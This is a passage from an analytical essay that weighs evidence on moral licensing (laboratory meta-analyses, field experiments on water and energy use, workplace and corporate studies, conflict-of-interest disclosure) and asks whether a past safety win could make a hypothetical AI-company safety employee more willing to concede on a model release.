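| Some | 38 | 3,138 | 83 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Explicit | 11 | 546 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The uncorrected averages rise steadily with observation, as the reputation theory predicts. But the studies also get smaller, and small studies in this literature report larger effects whether or not anyone is watching. Based on sample size alone, Kuper and Bott's line gives a rough predicted effect of 0.13 for a typical unobserved study, 0.25 for a partly observed one and 0.34 for an explicitly observed one. The first two predictions almost exactly match the averages in the table, so observation isn't needed to explain them. The third is only about half of the 0.65 found in explicitly observed studies.

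The case for observation therefore depends on 11 effects from 546 people. The corrected estimate is 0.51, a medium-sized effect, but the interval runs from 0.00 to 0.79. Correcting for publication bias also works less well with so few studies, because there is little pattern to detect. The Bayes factor for publication bias among these effects was 2, so the data barely show whether bias was present.

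The Bayes factor for licensing under observation was 9.14. That would raise the probability of such an effect from 50% to 90% for someone who began undecided, or from 20% to about 70% for someone who began more sceptical, perhaps because of the failed replications. Rotella and colleagues repeated the analysis with six other sets of starting assumptions. Five still favoured an effect, but the Bayes factors ranged from 0.73 to 18.88 and the estimated effects from 0.22 to 0.47.

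For unobserved studies, the abstract and the table give a Bayes factor of 0.11, which the paper calls moderate evidence against licensing. The text gives 0.36, which counts only as weak evidence. The figure of 0.36 is probably right for the main analysis, because the table lists a 26% probability that an effect exists, starting from 50%. A Bayes factor of 0.36 would produce that result, while 0.11 would give 10%. The abstract's wording is therefore stronger than the main analysis supports, though it may still be justified, because analyses with other starting assumptions gave Bayes factors between 0.04 and 0.23.

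### Whether observation explains the failed replications

Rotella and colleagues blame many of the failed replications on the move to online experiments. In-person experiments showed larger effects than online ones (0.30 against 0.09, before correction). Smaller in-person samples don't obviously explain this gap, because the in-person studies had more people on average, though one or two very large projects could have raised that average.

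However, this explanation doesn't fit the original studies well. Only 11 of the 119 classified effects came from explicitly observed participants, so most of the experiments that made licensing look well established must have involved people whom nobody was directly watching. If licensing needs an observer, those experiments should mostly have found no effect, and something else must explain why so many reported one. Publication bias is the obvious candidate. But if it produced the original results, it also explains why they failed to replicate, which makes the observation explanation unnecessary.

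Among the unobserved studies, the in-person ones averaged 0.25 and the online ones 0.06, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.06). The reputation theory could explain this if people feel more watched in a laboratory than at home, even when no one is observing them. But other theories could explain it too. For example, people may take a task more seriously in a laboratory and so learn more about themselves from it. And once Rotella and colleagues accounted for explicit observation and publication, whether a study was online made no reliable difference.

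A larger problem is that nobody randomly assigned these studies to be observed or unobserved. Random assignment within each experiment shows the good deed's effect in that experiment, but comparing experiments shows only a correlation. The observed studies could also differ from the rest in their tasks, participants or laboratory practices. Rotella and colleagues accept that their analysis cannot prove cause and effect, and that they had too few studies to test combinations of features. But they also say that no hidden difference could "explain away" the result, which seems too confident with 11 effects.

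If reputation drives licensing, a good deed should have the most effect when the same people see both it and the later compromise. Ferguson and colleagues compared studies that did not try to separate the two audiences, which had an average effect of 0.04, with studies that did, which averaged −0.09. The difference was not reliable. The test is weak, since many participants in the first group of studies probably had no real audience.

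A direct test would randomly assign people to do a good deed or a neutral task, and to be watched or left alone during both that task and the later choice. If being watched raises the effect from zero to 0.51, about 120 people in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it raises the effect only to 0.22, the lowest estimate from the alternative analyses, each group would need about 650 people.

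## Evidence from daily life, workplaces and companies

Outside the laboratory, researchers can follow people for days or years as they make decisions with real consequences, but they can rarely choose who does a good deed. Most wait for people to do one and then record what they do next. Because these good deeds are not randomly assigned, the people who do them may be unusual, and so may the days on which they do them. Some teams have avoided this problem by running randomised experiments in homes and workplaces.

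### Good and bad deeds reported by phone

For *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) recruited 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada. Five times a day for three days, the researchers asked them by smartphone whether they had done, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. Of the 13,240 reports, 29% described such an act.

Pacific Standard's *Searching for Everyday Morality* reports that people who said they had done something good earlier in the day were slightly more likely than average to report doing something bad later (about 4%) and slightly less likely to report another good deed (about 5%). It also reports that people who had received a kindness were about 11% more likely to do something good afterwards.

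The increase in bad deeds could come from differences between people. *Morality in everyday life* compares those who had done a good deed with the average for the whole sample, and some people notice or admit to more deeds than others. Someone who thinks of holding a door open as a moral act may also think of a sharp remark as an immoral one, and would then report more of both even if neither influenced the other. A day spent among other people would have a similar effect, since it offers more chances to be kind or rude.

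Neither explanation accounts for the drop in later good deeds, so licensing could still explain it. But a person who spends the morning driving a neighbour to hospital may have no time to help anyone else that day. People may also have done just as many good deeds but reported fewer. After telling the researchers about one good deed, some may have felt that mentioning a second on the same day would sound like boasting.

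### Saving water and using electricity

Meters avoid the problem of self-report. In *For better or for worse?*, Tiefenbeck, Staake and Roth (2013) studied 154 apartments in one residential complex. Residents who received weekly feedback on their water use cut it by 6.0%, but their electricity use rose by 5.6% compared with the control group. The team ruled out that residents were spending money saved on water, and considered the result consistent with licensing. The meters could not show whether anyone felt entitled to use more electricity.

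A larger experiment found no such effect. Goette and Lim (2025), in *Testing for Spillovers in Resource Conservation*, studied about 2,200 residents of four university colleges in Singapore, who did not know they were in an experiment. Randomly chosen bathrooms got shower heads with a light that turned from green to red as people used more water. Water use per shower fell by 15.9%, more than twice the saving in the earlier study, but the residents' use of air conditioning did not change.

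Goette and Lim could rule out an increase in air conditioning of more than about 12 minutes a day, or 5.6% of normal use. They think air conditioning probably drove the increase in electricity use in the earlier study. If so, air conditioning use must have risen there by more than 5.6%, because it was only part of the electricity bill, and an increase that large should have been detectable in Singapore.

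The Singapore experiment may not have been an ideal test of licensing. Residents paid for air conditioning by the minute, so rewarding themselves with more of it would have cost them money, and saving water because of a red light in the shower may feel more like responding to nagging than doing a good deed. But other experiments also give little reason to expect people to offset their savings. Goette and Lim describe three. In one, efforts to save water also reduced energy use in summer. In another, this happened only in households that already used water efficiently. In the third, saving hot water greatly reduced heating but left electricity use unchanged.

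Their own experiment did find what looks like licensing within showering. Posters showed some residents how their bathroom's recent water use ranked against others. Residents whose bathroom ranked at the median then used 1.3 litres less per shower. Those near the wasteful end (the 10th percentile) used 3.9 litres less, but those near the thrifty end (the 90th) used 1.2 litres more.

A bathroom can rank well by luck and then drift back to its usual level. Goette and Lim corrected for this using control bathrooms, which were also ranked but whose residents never saw the rankings. Any change linked to rank in those bathrooms could not be a reaction to the poster. After this correction, the pattern could still mean that thrifty residents felt licensed, or that people moved towards what their neighbours were doing. Only licensing predicts that the thrifty residents would also use more air conditioning,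 and they did not use more.

### Managers after an ethical day

Workplace evidence is closer to Ruth's situation but weaker in design. *When ethical leader behavior breaks bad* (Lin, Ma and Johnson, 2016) reports two studies that tracked a total of 172 supervisors over consecutive days. After days when they behaved more ethically, supervisors tended to be more abusive towards their subordinates. Mental fatigue and a feeling of having earned moral credit both seemed to explain part of the link.

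Fatigue alone could produce much of this pattern. Listening to complaints and enforcing rules is tiring, and tired people lose their tempers, as they would after a long day of budgeting. Tiredness can make a manager irritable even if the theory of ego depletion is wrong. In *Kick the Cat*, Ming, Bai and Lin (2020) surveyed 24 supervisors and 192 of their subordinates and linked supervisors' fatigue to abuse, with no good deed involved.

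Lin and colleagues measured both fatigue and moral credit, but they could not randomly assign either one. The two feelings may also occur together, since a supervisor who has had an exhausting day dealing with other people's misconduct may feel that they deserve some credit. Researchers can use statistics to estimate how much of the correlation with abuse is associated with each feeling, but not to show that either one caused the abuse.

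The good and bad behaviour may also share a cause. Suppose a manager discovers on Monday that someone has faked an expenses claim. He investigates fairly and reminds the team of the rules, which counts as ethical leadership. On Tuesday he is still angry about the claim and shouts at people. A diary would show an ethical day followed by an abusive one, but the fake claim caused both.

Even without fatigue or a shared cause, unusually good days tend to be followed by worse ones, because most days are closer to average. If r is the correlation between one day's score and the next, the best simple prediction is:

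tomorrow's score = usual score + r × (today's score − usual score)

Suppose a manager usually scores 2.0 on a scale of abusiveness, and his scores on consecutive days have a correlation of r = 0.2. If he scores 1.0 on an unusually ethical day, his predicted score for the next day is 1.8. That is a rise of 0.8 without any licensing, though he would still be less abusive than usual.

Short diaries create a related problem when researchers compare people with their own averages. If the manager averages 2.0 for abuse over five days and scores 1.0 on the ethical day, his other four days average 2.25. They look worse than usual only because the good day lowered his average. Over 20 days, the other 19 would average only 2.05. Researchers can remove much of this distortion by adjusting for the first day's abuse, but some will remain if their questionnaires measure abuse imprecisely.

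Diary studies also find the opposite sequence, in which people behave better after behaving badly. *Cleansing My Abuse* reports two daily studies in which supervisors who had been abusive felt guilty and then led their teams more constructively. Licensing and making amends could together make people alternate between good and bad behavior, and the supervisors' reported guilt suggests that conscience played some part. But ordinary day-to-day variation would also produce this alternation.

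### Helpfulness under pressure

Employees often do more than their jobs require, for example by covering for a colleague or staying late. Klotz and Bolino argued in a 2013 theory paper that this helpfulness can license later misconduct. According to *Will You Forgive Your Supervisor's Wrongdoings?*, they also argued that the earlier help limits the damage misconduct does to an employee's reputation. Because the 2013 paper offers only a theory, the evidence has to come from later studies.

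Yam, Klotz, He and Reynolds tested a version of moral licensing in *From Good Soldiers To Psychologically Entitled* (2017), which looked at people who help because they feel they have to. According to the British Psychological Society, participants who helped more for this reason were also more likely to admit to misconduct such as stealing supplies or making fun of a colleague. They also agreed more with statements such as "I deserve more things in my life." A second survey, of 180 Americans and their managers, again linked pressured helpfulness to misconduct, including outside work.

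This is odd evidence for licensing, because one can learn little about a person's character from a favour done under pressure. The employees may instead have felt that the company owed them something. A bullying manager could also have caused both the extra work and the theft. Where participants reported their own behaviour, those who were frank about stealing may also have been frank about helping unwillingly.

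If the finding is sound, it applies less to Ruth, who chose to fight in March, than to a colleague whose manager made him spend his weekends on safety paperwork. Yam recommends that companies make helping others the norm rather than an exception, so that people feel less entitled after doing it.

*Emotional and Subsequent Behavioral Responses After Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, a meta-analytic review from 2025, covers what employees feel and do after acting unethically on their employer's behalf. Some feel entitled because they have contributed to the company, and this feeling is associated with workplace deception and other misconduct. If such acts can license later ones, Ruth's agreement in October could make her next concession easier, since it helped the company meet its launch date. But this would be licensing without a good deed, and the association may also arise because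 people who feel entitled in general are more willing to break rules, both for their employer and for themselves.

*Perceived organizational status and bootleg innovation*, published in December 2025, applies the term "moral licensing" even more loosely, proposing that high-status employees draw on moral credits and credentials when they work on unauthorised projects. Greater autonomy and less fear of punishment would also explain why a senior employee may well feel free to ignore a rule. None of these surveys can show that doing good made anyone feel entitled.

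### Companies with good records

In *License to ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) studied 49 Fortune 500 firms and found that those with better records of social responsibility later behaved more irresponsibly. The link was stronger where the chief executive made a public display of being moral. Ormiston and Wong argued that good works give leaders moral credit, which they then use to treat others less well.

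But a large oil company can afford to build many schools, and it also has many pipelines that can leak. Large firms attract more journalists, who report both their good works and their scandals. A firm that expects trouble may give more to charity beforehand to protect its reputation. The people who run its charity programme are probably not the ones who decide to skip an inspection, so there may be no one person who both earns the moral credit and acts on it. The result about chief executives is more specific to licensing, but it comes from a comparison of only 49 firms.

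In their conceptual review *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct*, Bouzzine and Lueg (2023) advise companies to set up controls against licensing when they evaluate their social programmes. The value of such controls depends on whether good works cause misconduct, which experiments can test directly.

List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 1,500 people for a short job, which according to Quartz was simple transcription with 10% of the pay in advance. Shirking was 24% more common among workers randomly chosen to learn that the employer gave money to charity than among the others. An earlier version of the paper, from 2017, reported a 20% increase in shirking among more than 3,000 workers. Because of the random assignment, fatigue, personality and return to the average cannot easily explain the result.

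The wording of the message seems to have mattered. Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, point out that the 2017 effect was statistically significant only when the employer said it donated "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". Licensing could explain why, since this wording gives workers a share in the good deed. But finding a significant effect for one message and not for the other does not prove that their effects differed.

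In their own experiment, Burbano and Chiles hired online workers to make market research calls and leave voicemails. They secretly owned the phone numbers, so they knew which calls the workers had made. Workers who heard about the employer's good works falsely reported 0.65 fewer calls out of five than other workers did, though they were no less likely to claim bonuses they hadn't earned. In a separate survey, people who read about a responsible employer were no more likely to feel that they were doing good, but they said they would feel worse about lying to it.

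In a larger version, Burbano and Chiles (2022) hired 3,907 people to enter details on five websites (*Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*). In the control group, 22.0% skipped at least one site, compared with 18.8% of those who learned that the employer gave 5% of its profits to social and environmental causes. The gap was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for differences between workers.

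That adjustment is questionable because it included the time each worker took to finish the job. Skipping websites saves time, so the researchers were partly adjusting for the misconduct they wanted to explain. The safest reading of the raw figures is that the message did not make shirking worse and may have reduced it slightly. This message did not suggest that workers had a share in the donations, so both teams may be right about the messages they tested.

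A second result from Burbano and Chiles fits licensing better. Workers who said they often volunteered or gave to charity were 3 percentage points more likely to skip a website and 4 points more likely to make a false bonus claim. Some workers who cheated might have claimed to be generous to feel better about it, so the researchers asked again four months later under another employer's name. About half of the workers replied, and their answers were mostly similar.

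The second survey makes it less likely that guilt about cheating had changed the answers. But someone who lies about phone calls may also lie about volunteering in both surveys. Dishonesty alone would then produce the whole correlation, even if nobody had volunteered. And even if the reports of volunteering were true, people had chosen whether to volunteer rather than being assigned to do it.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

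Openness can also seem like a good deed. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested what happens when advisers disclose that they profit from giving bad advice. About 150 students took part in a task that involved guessing the value of coins in a series of jars. The guessers saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, so they relied on advisers who could look more closely.

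Advisers who earned more when the guesses were accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the guesses were too high suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about this incentive and about $24 if they did. The guessers who knew trusted the advice less, but not by enough to cancel out the extra exaggeration. Their average guess was about $18, compared with about $17 when the incentive was secret.

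Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure may have made advisers feel licensed. Once the client knows about the conflict of interest, an adviser can think that the client has had fair warning and is responsible for what happens next. This resembles a moral credential, because the disclosure makes exaggerated advice seem less like deception. It could also work like moral credit, if advisers felt that their honesty about the incentive had earned them some freedom to exaggerate.

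However, the experimenters had made the disclosure for the advisers, so it was hardly evidence of the advisers' good character. If disclosure eased their consciences, it probably did so by moving responsibility to the client, which would not require the advisers to have done anything good.

The advisers also had a strategic reason to exaggerate, which had nothing to do with conscience. An adviser who expects a client to subtract $4 from any suggestion can add $4 to offset the reduction. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain and colleagues studied both mechanisms and concluded that each can make disclosed advice more biased. The original coin experiment cannot show how much each contributed, because disclosure changed both the advisers' moral position and their expectations about the client.

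To separate licensing from strategy, an experimenter could tell advisers about the disclosure but assure them that clients would follow the advice anyway, which would make any extra exaggeration hard to explain as strategy. Researchers could also ask advisers what they expect. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) did this in an experiment with a different task and gave their conclusion in the title, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*.

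Disclosure can even improve advice. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. More advisers turned it down when they would have to disclose it, and their clients got better advice. In later work, Sah found that disclosure can also reduce bias when advisers are supposed to put their clients first, apparently because it reminds them of that duty.

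Suppose Ruth's manager offers to state in the release notes that one test is missing. She might feel that customers now have fair warning and agree more easily to the release. Or she might imagine having to explain that statement to customers, and so ask for the test after all.

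## Do the laboratory findings transfer to safety insiders?

No published study seems to have tested whether licensing affects safety staff at AI companies. Anyone who applies the research to Ruth therefore has to argue for it in steps, and the argument needs four premises:

1. Ruth counts the month's delay as her own good deed.
2. The delay raises her moral opinion of herself or her standing with colleagues.
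3. This lowers her resistance when her manager asks her to drop a test in October.
4. If she had spent March on routine work, she would have resisted more.

The last premise claims more than the one before it. Winning the delay could make Ruth feel entitled to relax but also more attached to testing, and the attachment could be the stronger effect. She might also have found another excuse if she had never won anything. Most licensing experiments test only whether the deed changed behaviour overall, so researchers usually have to infer what happened in between.

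### What critics of insiders argue

Many people think working at an AI company weakens a person's judgement, but it is hard to find anyone who blames moral licensing. The debate about Joe Carlsmith is an example. Carlsmith researched AI risk for nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, before moving to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology such companies are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. But he thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, and that working there might be the best way for him to help.

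Holly Elmore, who founded Pause AI US to campaign for a halt to AI development, called Carlsmith a "sellout" and his essay "grade A cope", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* (2025). One commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* thought he was "tying himself in knots" to justify a job he already knew was wrong. Another replied that he had more likely just weighed the objections differently.

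The critics are accusing Carlsmith of rationalisation, which means wanting to do something and then finding reasons for it. That doesn't require an earlier good deed, since someone who has never done anything for safety can also rationalise taking a well-paid job.

Elmore had already made a broader charge in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025). She thinks one safety-minded employee cannot influence a company of a thousand people, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way". She believes people who join to steer the company have been "frogboiled", or changed so gradually that they did not notice. One reader replied that the claim of inevitable corruption did not match their impression of the people involved.

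Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, similarly argues that long hours among colleagues on similar pay make it hard to keep perspective. Rogero (2025), in *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, thinks the major labs cannot tell when their efforts are failing, and that people who join them probably won't be able to either.

Academic versions of the charge also don't rely on moral licensing. *AI virtues* (2020) applies the idea of moral disengagement to people who work on AI. Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the techniques people use to switch off their moral concerns. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) discusses "ethics-washing", in which a company uses ethics to improve its reputation without letting ethics limit what it does. This doesn't require any employee to feel licensed by past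 good deeds.

Elmore's and Ellen's arguments imply that Ruth will become more accommodating the longer she stays, whether or not she wins anything. Licensing implies that she will be more accommodating than a similar colleague who has been there just as long but hasn't won anything. If Elmore is right, Ruth should leave, but if licensing is the problem, she could stay and be especially careful after a success.

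The closest thing to moral credit in these exchanges came from a reader of *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*. This reader estimated that a well-paid employee who quit could end up donating $100,000 a year less, and encouraged staff to give more to a charity for farmed shrimp instead of quitting. But this is an explicit argument about consequences, which anyone can check by comparing the good the money does with the harm the job does. Licensing would mean that donating made the job *feel* more acceptable, even if the harm outweighed the good.

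The fact that nobody mentions licensing is only weak evidence that it isn't happening. In the discussion under Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee listed several things that probably bias them, including their social environment, a stable high-status job, and the pleasure of being in the know. They thought owning shares in the company mattered very little, because they had never noticed themselves thinking about the shares when arguing for something commercially costly. Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The same applies to past good deeds, so what Ruth did in March could have affected her decision in October even if she never thought about it then.

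### Whose good deed the delay was

In most experiments, the good deed is clearly the participant's own, such as choosing the applicant or buying the light bulb. Ruth's delay depended on her manager's approval and other people's test results, so she may not see it as her own good deed.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* cites relevant interview studies. In one, people responsible for ethics at their companies had come to treat it as a process to manage. In another, AI practitioners felt that powerful institutions had displaced their own responsibility. If Ruth feels this way, she may take little credit for the delay. But she would probably also see the October release as somebody else's decision, so she wouldn't need a licence to accept it. Both attitudes make licensing a less likely explanation for her concession.

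She might also think the delay was too small to be proud of. Carlsmith wrote that part of him felt heavy about his new role, because humanity was not ready for the kind of AI it might involve. To someone with that view, an extra month of testing could seem tiny compared with the problem. But Monin and Miller's participants seem to have treated choosing the best applicant for a job as proof of their good character, so people may not need much to feel proud of themselves. Nobody has measured what safety staff feel after a win.

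Insisting on a test may feel like ordinary work to staff whose job is to test models. Similarly, an accountant who finds an error has done something useful but may not feel more virtuous for it. Getting the same test run could, however, count as a good deed for an engineer who spoke up outside her role.

### Standing with colleagues and private credit

Ruth's colleagues saw what she did in March, and most of them will see what she does in October. This seems to make licensing more likely, since the corrected effect in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* was 0.51 when somebody was explicitly watching and about zero otherwise. Rotella and colleagues speculate that it takes less effort to keep a good reputation than to earn one. If so, someone with a good reputation can do slightly less than before and still keep it, as long as they don't look like a hypocrite.

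Observers do seem forgiving. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* (2022) describes earlier findings that people condemn a hit-and-run or an affair less if they know the person had helped the homeless. Subordinates were also more tolerant of an abusive supervisor who had previously behaved well. Ruth's colleagues on the safety team may therefore give her the benefit of the doubt over one missing test, and she may expect them to.

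But her manager wants her to agree. Saying yes doesn't risk her reputation with him, so she doesn't need her win in March to excuse it. If the delay annoyed him and the people preparing the launch, she may even agree in October to repair the damage. The win would then lead to the concession because it had *lowered* her standing. A reputational licence could only help with people who would think less of her for agreeing, and they may not be in the meeting.

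The usual story about insiders is also more about conscience than reputation, since it holds that Ruth privately feels she has earned some leeway. Rotella and colleagues regard the evidence for this kind of licensing as inconclusive. They also doubt that people routinely reflect on their moral worth after doing something good, because people could be thinking about something else. Ruth, for example, might spend the evening after her win worrying about how to fill the extra month.

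A reputational licence would also make Ruth concede more easily among people who watched her fight in March than alone at her desk with a release form. A change of staff between March and October could weaken the effect, because new colleagues would not know her record. Rotella and colleagues advise experimenters to keep the same observers throughout for this reason. Neither effect would be expected if the licence came from Ruth's private sense of moral credit, since that would not depend on who was present.

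### Agreeing to a release and failing to object

Ruth's decision in October is ambiguous. The model may be safe without the missing test, and she can give a respectable technical reason for agreeing. In the debate about Carlsmith, one reader argued that people are so bad at measuring AI risk that even honourable ones may rationalise their choices. Moral credentials should be useful in ambiguous situations like this.

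However, the pooled experiments do not show that ambiguity makes licensing stronger. Rotella and colleagues had coders rate the ambiguity of the later behaviour on a four-point scale. The coders rated hiring an unqualified White candidate over a qualified Black one as clear, for example, and hiring a White candidate over an equally qualified Black one as highly ambiguous. Before correction for publication bias, the average effect was 0.18 for the clearest behaviour (23 effects) and 0.27 for the most ambiguous (34 effects). This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). The coders may have seen the acts differently from the participants, so the result is only modest evidence against the theory, but it gives no reason to expect a larger effect in Ruth's case.

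Whether the two acts belonged to the same domain also made no reliable difference. The effect averaged 0.17 when they did and 0.23 when they didn't. So licensing does not seem more or less likely because Ruth's win and her concession both concern testing.

The form of Ruth's concession may matter more. Ferguson and colleagues found licensing when people could do something bad, but an effect near zero when they could only do less good. Suppose Ruth's manager ends a meeting by saying the model will ship without the test unless anyone objects, and Ruth keeps quiet. She has failed to do something good, so her silence is more like giving less to charity than like cheating. Many concessions in organisations probably happen this way, because keeping quiet is easier than signing an approval.

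If Ruth has to sign a form stating that testing is adequate, her decision looks more like doing something bad. The relevant average is then 0.25, but correcting for publication bias brings that close to zero as well. Neither kind of experiment matches her situation very closely. The experiments on doing less good mostly concern things like donations and favours, where nobody has a manager waiting for an answer.

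### What Ruth would have done without the win

Several features of a safety win suggest that it would make Ruth stricter. Donnelly and colleagues list conditions under which people stay consistent with their past good deeds, and Ruth seems to meet three of them: the win required sacrifice, it happened fairly long ago, and she is committed to safety. She may also meet a fourth, thinking about abstract traits instead of concrete actions, depending on how she remembers what she did.

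These conditions are not a reliable guide, and Donnelly and colleagues themselves describe the question as poorly understood. They come from separate experiments, many of them small. Nobody has shown what happens when several conditions hold at once, or whether seven months in a career counts as "distant" in the sense used in the experiments. Still, anyone who predicts licensing for Ruth has to explain why she should be an exception to most of these conditions.

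Public commitments could bind insiders further, because they would be embarrassing to break. Carlsmith wrote that he would treat losing the freedom to write as he wished as a strong reason to leave Anthropic. He also wrote that if he concluded that joining had been a mistake, he hoped he would admit it and leave. A reader of Elmore's post suggested that staff announce "yellow lines" that would make them seriously reconsider staying and "red lines" at which they would leave.

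A promise is a good deed planned for later, and planned good deeds may also license people. In Rotella and colleagues' analysis, studies of intended good behaviour had the largest average effect of any type, 0.53 before correction. That average was based on only five effects and 553 people, and its interval ran from 0.13 to 0.92. Kuper and Bott concluded that publication bias has probably inflated licensing effects in general, so the true figure may be much smaller. Even so, Ruth should be wary of a resolution such as "I'll leave if it gets really bad", which could make her feel better about staying without ever requiring her to go. "I'll resign if we release a model that failed this test" is harder to reinterpret.

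Ruth may also feel licensed by other things, such as her team's good reputation or the careers she gave up to work on safety. The March delay may then add very little, and she would be no more accommodating than a colleague without a safety win, even if both felt entitled to compromise. The broad worry about insiders would then be harder to refute, but it would no longer be the claim that a safety win causes a concession.

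### The gap between a laboratory and a company

Even a reliable laboratory effect would have to survive a large change of setting.

| | Typical experiment | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Time between the two acts | Minutes | Seven months |
| Cost of the good deed | A few minutes' effort | A month of argument and some risk to her career |
| Audience | Nobody, or strangers | Her manager and long-standing colleagues |
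| Stakes of the later choice | A rating, or a few dollars | The release of a powerful AI model |
| Pressure to give way | Little or none | A manager, a launch date and a salary |
| Number of choices | One | Many, over years |

The time gap is a serious problem because the pooled evidence barely covers it. Ferguson and colleagues left out studies that measured the second act in a later session, so we cannot tell from their averages whether a licence lasts until the following week. If the feeling fades within a day, Ruth's win might affect what she agrees to that afternoon but not in October. She could renew the feeling by recalling March just before the October meeting, but she would probably also recall why she had wanted the tests.

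In the experiments where someone was watching, the participants and observers had not met before, so one good deed was a large part of what the observer knew about the participant. Ruth's colleagues have years of other evidence about her, so one more win should change their opinion less. Licensing might still occur among people who know each other, and Rotella and colleagues cite one study that found it among friends.

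In experiments with real money, the average licensing effect was 0.15, compared with 0.21 when the later choice was hypothetical. The difference could be chance, so licensing does not clearly depend on the choice being hypothetical, although the interval for real money just includes zero (−0.01 to 0.30). But the sums were far smaller than those at AI companies. A student in the green-shopping experiment could take at most $5 from the envelope, while a reader of Carlsmith's essay put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000.

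High stakes could weaken a moral licence or make it irrelevant. Ruth may think much harder about releasing a dangerous model than a participant thinks about a rating scale, so a vague feeling of entitlement would influence her less. The pressure from her salary and her manager may also be so strong that she would give way with or without the win. In either case, the same psychological effect would change fewer decisions than it does in a laboratory.

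The two-step experiment also measures only how one deed affects one choice, so it cannot show whether such effects add up or cancel out over a career. Ruth will win some arguments and lose others, and each may affect the next. A single concession might use up her moral credit, make her feel guilty enough to fight harder, or make further concessions seem normal.

### Ruth with three effect sizes

The figures below illustrate how much licensing would matter if it did carry over to safety staff. They are hypothetical, because nobody has measured how often safety staff agree to requests like the one Ruth faces.

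Imagine a large number of people in Ruth's position. Some are more ready to agree than others, and their readiness follows a bell curve. Everyone above a certain point on the curve agrees. A safety win moves each person up the curve by d standard deviations, which carries some of them past that point. If a share p would agree without a win, the share who agree after one is:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d)

Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, turning a share of people into a position on the bell curve. For example, if half would agree without a win, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0. Adding 0.15 gives 0.15, and Φ(0.15) is about 0.56, so about 56% would agree after a win.

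| Share who agree without a win | After a win, d = 0 | After a win, d = 0.15 | After a win, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 24% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 56% | 69% |
| 80% | 80% | 84% | 91% |

A d of 0 is close to the corrected estimates for people who were not being watched. A d of 0.15 matches the large replication of Monin and Miller's first study, and 0.5 is close to the corrected estimate for people under explicit observation. None of these figures comes from a workplace.

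With d = 0, the March delay has nothing to do with Ruth's decision, and anyone who wants to understand it should look at the launch date and her manager. With d = 0.15 and a starting point of 50%, the win changes the decision of about six people in 100. Since 56 agree in total, only about one in nine of those who concede does so because of the win. (This assumes that a win never makes anybody stricter. If it does, the six could be the balance of a larger number who loosened and a smaller number who tightened.)

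An effect of 0.5 would be a concern. From the same 50% starting point, 69 of 100 people would agree after a win, and licensing would account for 19 of them, or more than a quarter. But Ruth is under a lot of pressure in October, so 80% may be a more realistic starting point. Then 91 of 100 would agree after a win, and 80 of them would have agreed anyway. Even with this effect, the largest of the three, a critic who blamed licensing for Ruth's concession would be wrong about seven times in eight.

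Small effects can matter more for a company than for any one employee. Suppose that a release needs the agreement of five people, all of whom have had a recent safety win, and that each decides independently. If each has an 80% chance of agreeing without licensing, all five agree 33% of the time. A licensing effect of d = 0.15 raises this to 42%, and d = 0.5 raises it to 62%. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because real colleagues influence one another and rarely all have recent wins, but they show how a small change in each person's willingness to agree could weaken a safeguard that lets any one person block a release.

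The win could also make Ruth less likely to agree. If this effect were as strong as the one small favours seem to have on later behaviour in foot-in-the-door experiments (d = −0.44), the share of people in her position who agreed would fall from 50% to 33%. This drop is nearly three times the rise that a licensing effect of d = 0.15 would produce.

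## Case evidence from governments and AI companies

One of the closest parallels to Ruth's situation comes from the American government during the Vietnam War.

### George Ball and the "favorite dove"

James Thomson worked on East Asian policy in Washington from 1961 to 1966 and came to doubt the Vietnam War. In his *Atlantic* essay *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968), he asked what had become of other officials who had doubts. He concluded that their colleagues had tamed them by making them feel at home. He called this the "domestication of dissenters".

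Thomson's main example is George Ball, then the second most senior official at the State Department. When Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. Every so often they asked him to make his case, and then they escalated the war. "Ball felt good, I assume," Thomson writes, because he had fought for what was right. The others felt good because they had given the case against escalation a full hearing. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", and Thomson's own boss at the White House called him his "favorite dove". Thomson admits the nickname gave him a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance.

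Ball himself is a poor example of licensing, even though Thomson's account resembles it. Thomson was guessing how Ball felt, and he doesn't describe Ball becoming any softer on the war. The only clear concession that the good feeling could explain is that Ball stayed until the autumn of 1966. The officials who disagreed with Ball fit the idea better, because they felt they had been fair by listening to him and then did what they had wanted to do all along. Licensing may likewise affect Ruth's manager rather than Ruth. Having heard her out in March, he may feel freer to press her in October.

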